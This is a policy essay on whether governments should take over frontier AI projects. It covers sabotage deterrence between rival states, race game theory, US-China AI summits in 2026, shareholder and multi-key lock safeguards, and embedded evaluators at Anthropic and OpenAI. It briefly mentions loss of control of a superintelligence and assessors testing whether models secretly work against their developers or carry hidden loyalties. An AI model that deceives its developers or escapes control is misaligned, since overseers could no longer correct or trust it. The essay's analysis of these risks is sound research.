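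The claim is weakest on funding for a joint project without the United States. Belfield cites reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. That is at most €20 billion a year, or about 3% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Such a project could give Europe a capable model, but not one that could seriously compete with an American project's.

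Allies can probably bargain, but mostly before they sign an agreement and mostly as a group. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could together delay a new American cluster, but each has a reason to make a separate deal, and Washington would presumably offer one.

### Why a rival may see a bid for dominance

Rival states have to infer a project's purpose from what it does. A company that sells to anyone who pays is obviously trying to make money. If a state project takes chips out of commercial use, hides its results and gives up the income from sales, it must have some other purpose, and a military planner in Beijing would assume the most threatening one.

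In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the worst case *trampling*, in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will ever give a state such an advantage. But a rival that believes the United States might gain one could attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war.

A takeover may not change this belief much. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. According to that research, Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power, though it was a private firm. The heads of private companies have also said alarming things. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If Chinese officials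 already treat American companies as arms of the state, they would learn less from nationalisation than an observer who believed the companies were independent.

Even a moderate change can matter, as an invented example shows. Sabotage pays for a rival when

belief in hostile use × loss × chance of success > cost of sabotage

Suppose a rival state would lose 100 if the AI were used against it. Sabotage would prevent that loss half the time, but would carry an expected loss of 20 for the rival, including the risk of retaliation. The rival will then sabotage the project only if it puts the probability of hostile use above 0.4. While companies run the project, it puts that probability at 0.2, so the expected benefit of sabotage is 10, which is less than the expected loss of 20. If a takeover raises its estimate to 0.5, the expected benefit rises to 25 and the rival will choose sabotage.

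Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme centralisation makes a project more vulnerable to a single attack. If moving all the chips to one site raised the chance that sabotage succeeds from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of hostile use above which sabotage is worthwhile for a rival would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. If the government instead spread the chips over many protected sites and cut the chance of success to 0.2, sabotage would not be worthwhile even for a rival certain of hostile use.

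### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed turning this danger into a source of stability through *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They might begin by secretly sabotaging a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked. Knowing this should deter each state from trying. The proposal also includes controls to keep advanced chips away from terrorists, and investment in national competitiveness.

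The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the balance that discouraged the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. That balance relied on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

V is the value of winning, I is the up-front cost, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, winning has to be worth only 122 to justify a first strike with a 90% chance of success. If the chance is 10%, winning has to be worth 9,100, so both sides wait.

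In the paper's model of a race to AGI, a state that expects to lose has a reason to act early. If the winner controls its AGI, the loser has no means left to retaliate. If the winner loses control of it, the loser suffers the full disaster too.

Mazarr, of RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The nuclear balance held because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy. He also doubts that the threat is believable. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to attack, because AI progress comes in many small steps. Each side would watch the other closely, and a mistake could start a war.

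The proposal depends on states seeing each other's progress, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Barnett and Scher see a related difficulty in that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough for foreign states to look inside and cause damage. A government that took over a project to reach RAND's fifth security level would be trying to keep those states out too.

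*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would remain as a threat. A state that could once have quietly ruined a rival's training run would then have to choose between accepting the project and starting a war.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that the tension comes from building superintelligence and would exist without their policy. This is a good answer to the charge that they invented the danger, but it does not show that announcing threats reduces it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect its data centres, power grid and public services well enough that an attack would gain little. His plan relies on AI advancing gradually and unevenly. If one project suddenly pulled far ahead,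 a promise not to attack it would be very hard to keep.

### Why the reasons for racing undermine the race

Corin Katzke, who helped coin the term soft nationalisation, and Gideon Futerman argue against an American race to superintelligence using its supporters' own assumptions. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that a country that believes both should be afraid to race.

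If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack an American project before it finished. The United States could avoid this only if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, could not see how close the project was, or expected to win the race itself. If China had not noticed, there would be no race to win. The project would be very difficult to hide because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. And if China thought it could win, the race would be so close that either side would risk losing it by stopping for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to use force if it cannot.

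If AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, an accident would be both more likely and more serious. An AI would probably gain that advantage only by improving very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would also be more dangerous than losing control of a weaker one. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

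Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table uses their numbers and lists your result before your rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| You race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your rival holds back, you get 10 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If it races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever you think the chance that your rival is doing so exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. Even quite unreliable inspections could therefore give you enough confidence to hold back.

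The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning alone. If that value is 9 instead of 2, the state must be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back before it makes sense to do the same. If the value is above 10, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A president who trusts the engineers to control a superintelligence, and does not mind concentrated power, may well value victory that highly. The argument against racing is strongest for people who take the dangers of AI as seriously as its military promise.

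Katzke and Futerman also describe a situation in which a cautious government would race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. It would change its mind only if its estimate for China fell below 10%. A government takeover of a project on either side would probably raise the other side's estimate that its rival will build superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

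### Could state control make promises easier to keep?

A government takeover could plausibly make it easier to carry out an agreement with China to limit training runs. Today, an American president who promised such limits would need a law from Congress, a regulator with enough staff, and several companies that either obeyed or lost in court. If the state ran the only frontier project, the president could order it to stop.

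Inspectors would also have fewer places to visit. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. A superintelligence project on its own sites might meet both, especially if it kept its training clusters away from the computers that the armed forces use every day. A state takeover is one way to separate the project like this, though Katzke and Futerman do not say that the state must own it.

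Private ownership has not prevented inspections in the past. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years watching the gates of a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. State control has sometimes helped a government cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then developed them on a huge scale through Biopreparat, a state organisation that appeared to do civilian research.

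According to Patell and Guest, a rival would need to believe that the AI systems it knows about are harmless to it and that there are no others. A single state project makes the known systems easier to check, if the government admits inspectors. But it makes hidden systems harder to rule out, because companies unintentionally reveal a lot when they publish accounts, advertise products and lose staff to competitors. A classified project would not make public filings like the stock market filing that describes Anthropic's computing commitments.

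Enforcement is also weak because a president who can halt a state project by order can restart it the same way. Patell and Guest call the broader problem the *type shift problem*: a government's aims may change, through an election or because great power makes its leaders more ambitious. They add a *power shift problem*, in which a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may no longer matter to it once it has a decisive advantage. For example, a government could put $100 billion in escrow and forfeit the money if it broke its word, but a state about to dominate the world might accept that loss.

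Spending money just to prove good faith works even less well, because an aggressive government would pay as readily as a peaceful one to avoid an attack while it finished its project. But reassurance can be partial. In the sabotage example, the United States would only need to lower its rival's belief from 0.5 to below 0.4, and inspections and public limits on what its models may do might together achieve that.

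State control seems to make it easier for a government to keep its promises but harder for other states to check that it has. State control would help an agreement most if the government let inspectors in from the beginning, which governments don't usually do with secret projects.

### How China directs and pays for its companies

China has not gathered its AI companies into a state project, but the state is involved in their work in many ways. In 2017 the science ministry assigned leading companies fields to develop: self-driving cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. Since 2023 companies have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security review before launch. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The special management shares and travel limits described earlier add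 to the state's control.

The state also provides money. It created the third round of its national chip fund in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025. Local governments give start-ups vouchers for computing time, and in 2025 several cities invested in Zhipu, a leading model developer.

Even so, private companies pay for much of the frontier work. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the AI fund.

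A formal takeover would damage trust in the United States more than trust in China. American officials already assume that a Chinese company will do what the state asks, because Chinese law requires it. If Beijing nationalised DeepSeek, an American planner's estimate of the probability of hostile use might rise only from 0.45 to 0.5. American companies sometimes refuse their government in public and sue it, as Anthropic did. These disputes give foreign governments some evidence that the White House does not decide everything the companies do, and a takeover would remove that evidence.

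Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights. These releases do little to reassure the Pentagon about what the companies keep private, but they give other countries copies that Beijing cannot take back if its policy changes.

In Mazarr's reading, most reports on Chinese official thinking show that China sees the competition as gradual and does not expect a sudden strategic defeat. If this is right, Beijing is not close to considering sabotage. An American state project whose declared aim was dominance would be one of the more likely things to change Beijing's view.

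### What governments promised in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House in late September 2026. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). Accounts differ on the main result, a line of communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes an agreement to create one. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports only that the two sides would continue an AI dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

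The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly after Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they still disagreed strongly about anything broader.

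The most concrete promise came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC after the trip that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that a general once approved the whole operation. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower promise to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

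Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
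3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The announcement names no other country that supports the compact. Britain plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026), so the guardrails do not yet bind companies in Britain either. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block an agreement there.

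| Talks or proposal | What the governments have said | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a safety channel | More talks, and perhaps a way to report incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | No published rule, deadline or inspection |
| Manchester Compact | Britain's four guardrails | Nothing unless G20 members agree, and G20 declarations are not legally binding |

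None of these would require the United States or China to tell anyone before taking over an AI company. After a takeover, a government could still use the safety channel to explain what the project was for, but its rival could not check the explanation. The third guardrail in the British proposal would be the hardest to keep. Many governments might accept independent experts inside a private laboratory, but after a takeover the same rule would mean letting outsiders examine a secret state project.

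## Terms that could keep a partnership shared

Partners who fear a takeover have to agree on protective terms beforehand, because the government can rewrite them afterwards. Partners can judge each term by which step towards government control it blocks, who enforces it, and whether the government can cancel it alone. Whether it can be cancelled that way depends on who acts for the government. A president can quickly withdraw a pledge but needs Congress to repeal a law, and even Congress has no power over a data centre in Norway.

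### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. His most detailed example is a single American company, AGI Corp. Anyone can buy its shares, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Charities ideally own a significant part. The company's charter requires stronger oversight than most large companies have, such as more frequent board meetings.

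The US government still sets safety standards. It can forbid a product, halt the development of more advanced models until the company meets the standards, and vet technical staff. In return it promises not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

Since a later president could break that promise, Bostrom adds other protections. Treaties could cover foreign investments, and the company could keep some data centres, patents and model weights abroad, where the US government could not easily seize them. He also wants political and business leaders to own shares, so that they would have a financial reason to oppose a takeover. Multinationals similarly bring in prominent local families as partners in countries with weak courts.

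In June 2025, Bostrom thought the AI industry already roughly resembled his model. Anthropic's planned stock market listing would bring the industry closer to that model, although the founders would keep most of the votes.

He also argues that the model could make extreme concentrations of power less likely, because the company and the host government would each have a veto. A state project needs only the government's approval for a dangerous step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a president will want to use AGI against political opponents. That is the risk if the state runs the project. If a company runs it, and there is a 10% chance that its leaders would agree to help, the risk falls to 1%. But the veto protects less when the company can't easily refuse. A company that depends on the government for permits and chips might agree half the time, which would put the risk at 5%.

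Bostrom leaves open the choice between one AGI company and several, which affects how well a company could refuse the government. To get a single company, the government might license only AGI Corp and let it buy its competitors. AGI Corp would then owe its monopoly to the government it is supposed to be able to refuse. If there were several companies, each would be more independent, but one company's refusal would achieve less because a competitor could sell the government the product instead.

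Bostrom's model protects ownership and income rights much better than decision rights. He points out that the US government already has great control over defence companies such as Lockheed Martin without owning them, through purchases, security clearances and officials stationed in their factories. His model doesn't rule out the same methods for AGI. He even expects a fast-moving project to need unusually close ties with the government, possibly including officials inside the company, because ordinary regulation would be too slow. His terms would therefore make an outright seizure harder but would do little to prevent the gradual growth of government control that usually comes before it.

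### Who would own the shares, and could they keep them?

The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so a project that sells shares will mostly belong to the rich. But Bostrom argues that ownership of a national project would be even more unequal across the world. He measures this with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything, and estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. For a US government project in which every American had an equal stake, it would be about 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's people would own everything. Governments, charities and pension funds could also buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them.

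The comparison treats a share as a measure of influence as well as income, but in Bostrom's own example shares carry different numbers of votes: Class A shares have one each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Everyone in the world might be able to buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and founders might receive Class C. If 99% of the shares were Class A and 1% were Class C, the Class C holders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that both votes and profits should ideally be widely held. An American with no savings would have no vote at AGI Corp, but could vote in the election that chose a state project's leaders.

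The model also protects the gains of founders and early investors, which governments could tax but not confiscate. Anyone who thinks these people made the world more dangerous by starting the race will find that hard to accept.

The other main objection is that a determined host state can override foreign owners. During the First World War, the US government seized the American business of Bayer, the German drug company, on the grounds that it was foreign-owned, and auctioned it off in December 1918. Chinese shareholders in AGI Corp would be in a similar position in a war over Taiwan, which is when Washington would most want full control of the company.

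Bostrom accepts that AGI companies may be easier targets than defence contractors, because they may make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public may blame them for unemployment. If the US government broke its word, other countries could seize the data centres on their territory. That would make a takeover less rewarding, but it would not return the American data centres to their owners.

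### Locks that need several keys

In one of Bostrom's protections, which does not rely on courts, a group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the company's American data centres at regular intervals. The machines would run only while they received enough messages. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop them, leaving only three. If the machines needed all nine messages, any one country could stop them.

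From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of Thor missiles in England. Launching an armed missile took two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. Multi-party locks on AI data centres are still only proposals. Forethought's plan includes shutdown switches, and Belfield's includes chips that would need every party's approval for a large training run.

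Belfield's version is more precise than Bostrom's. Approval for each training run would let the other parties object earlier and with less disruption. If Bostrom's key holders stopped a data centre over one run, they might also cut off hospitals and companies that used its models. They would hesitate to do that over anything short of a seizure, so officials could still expand their control in small steps.

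Either lock has to keep working after a government takes control of the building. The government's engineers could try to replace the parts that check for approval, or copy the weights to machines without a lock. Even if they succeeded, the delay would make a takeover less valuable, as in the earlier worked example.

### Contracts and laws

Most other safeguards rely on a contract or an act of Congress. In the table, "president" covers everyone in the executive branch.

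| Term | Step it blocks | Who enforces it | Can the president cancel it alone? | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits on use | Officials put the model to new uses | The company, then a court | Yes, by ending the contract | In some military contracts |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers outlast the emergency | Congress, by refusing to renew them | Not if renewal needs a new law | Yes, but some allow the president to renew |
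| Prior consent of Congress | An agency acquires a company | Courts, if someone can sue | No | For whole companies, but not for smaller steps |
| Court review | Officials use powers they do not have | Judges | No, but officials may have another power that judges cannot review | Yes, with gaps |
| Protected whistleblowers | Officials expand their control in secret | Inspectors general and courts | Partly, by revoking clearances | For some staff |
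| A second supplier | All work moves to one project | Congress, through the budget | Not easily, if Congress sets money aside | In practice, but no law guarantees it for frontier AI |

A written clause can do little if the customer has other suppliers, as the limits Anthropic sought show. OpenAI's contract is stronger in one respect, because it refers to the rules as they stood at signing. Mining companies use similar *stabilisation clauses* to protect against later changes in a host country's laws.

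A Supreme Court case suggests that the US government can break such a promise and owe only damages. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but the institutions did not get the rules back. An AI company in the same position might win damages years after the armed forces had started using its model as they liked.

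Expiry dates work only if the president can't extend them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019. The temporary powers in the Defense Production Act are safer because they lapse unless Congress passes a new law, though Congress often extends such powers as part of a larger bill, with little debate.

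A 1945 law says that a federal agency may acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if another law specifically authorises it. This would be an obstacle to a president who wanted to take the most drastic step, buying a frontier laboratory and running it as a department. But it does not clearly cover a minority stake like the government's in Intel, a veto over releases, or an order that gives one company the other companies' chips. Congress could extend the rule to those cases. In 2023 it also forbade the president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, though no court has tested that law. Congress could write a similar rule to protect allies in a joint AI project.

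Whistleblower laws have gaps that would matter in a secret AI project. A federal law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it excludes work for the intelligence agencies. An engineer who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe may also find it hard to call the danger specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. She also wants the project to give anonymous objectors a surrogate who argues for them until the project resolves the dispute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees against retaliation by their company, but it can't stop the federal government from revoking an employee's security clearance.

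Congress can fund a second supplier even if the executive branch wants only one. For several years it paid for an alternative F-35 engine that the Pentagon said it did not need. The Pentagon cancelled the engine in 2011, after the House voted to cut the money. A second frontier AI project would cost far more if customers were not paying for it. Having two projects would let Congress compare their claims, but Anthropic's dispute showed that it would not necessarily help a company that wanted to refuse an order.

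The SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills on frontier AI, would put government evaluators inside companies to monitor them for the government. Since late 2026, some companies have also let in assessors who don't work for the government.

### Independent assessors inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, were working inside the company with nearly the same access as its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff use company equipment and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

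METR's first report under this kind of access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence for them, so readers know that they can't check those conclusions.

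In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and conversations with staff, to see whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with limits on what staff have said |
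| METR | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems later | Its findings, after OpenAI has had a chance to redact confidential information |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning and OpenAI's own tests for deception | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help find faults during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though it mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

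Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its pilot with OpenAI, which puts six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and concludes that the programme is welcome but does not fulfil Altman's promise.

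Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

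In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

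The announced assignments cover the companies' models and safety practices, but not the government's conduct. Assessors might still notice some government misconduct, since an assessor who tests a model for hidden loyalties could find one that officials had ordered as easily as one that the chief executive had. But the government could classify the model, and assessors without clearances would then have to leave. Assessors would also miss informal pressure, such as an official phoning a company to ask it to delay a release.

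Some assessors may not want to criticise officials. Accenture, which Anthropic has also hired as an evaluator, helps governments to adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to fund them.

Those standards could cover the government's conduct. A company could show its assessors every official request to change, delay or withhold a model, and the assessors could publish the number of requests and send the details to Congress. A partial precedent is American surveillance law, which since 2015 has let companies publish the number of secret national security orders they receive in broad bands, such as 0 to 499. A similar count for AI would not reveal what officials had asked for, but Congress could see that something had changed if requests jumped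 from two a year to fifty. Assessors' contracts can't guarantee this disclosure by themselves, because the government is not a party to them and can forbid the company to disclose a request.

### Could the company escape democratic control?

Terms strong enough to restrain a president may also restrain voters. Under Bostrom's model, if voters elected a Congress to take half of the AI companies' shares for the public, as Senator Sanders proposes, taking them would break the government's promises. Foreign governments, which American voters cannot remove, could then switch off data centres in the United States. The company's lawyers could also cite the same promises to oppose safety rules that reduced its profits.

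The arrangement with METR has already produced a small dispute of this kind. On 4 December Anthropic declined to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report, saying that publication could help other AI developers. In a letter the same day, the committee's chair asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that Parliament needs such evidence to judge the risks to the country (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic has a fair reason to keep the details from its competitors, but it is much less clear why a nonprofit it chose should see them and an elected committee should not.

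A government can protect investors and still carry out a democratic decision. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early. The Swedish company Vattenfall sued, partly under an investment treaty, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it and three other companies about €2.4 billion, but the stations still closed. Treaty protection for AGI Corp's shareholders could similarly let a legislature take control openly if it paid compensation. The compensation would have to be affordable, though, or only a very rich country could change its policy.

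Requiring an act of Congress for a takeover is therefore safer than making a takeover impossible. The same principle could apply to technical locks. If American courts and congressional committees held some of the keys, a president could not start a forbidden training run alone, but Congress could change the rules by passing a law. Allies would gain less from this arrangement than from holding keys themselves. And a president whose party controlled both houses might get such a law passed within weeks.
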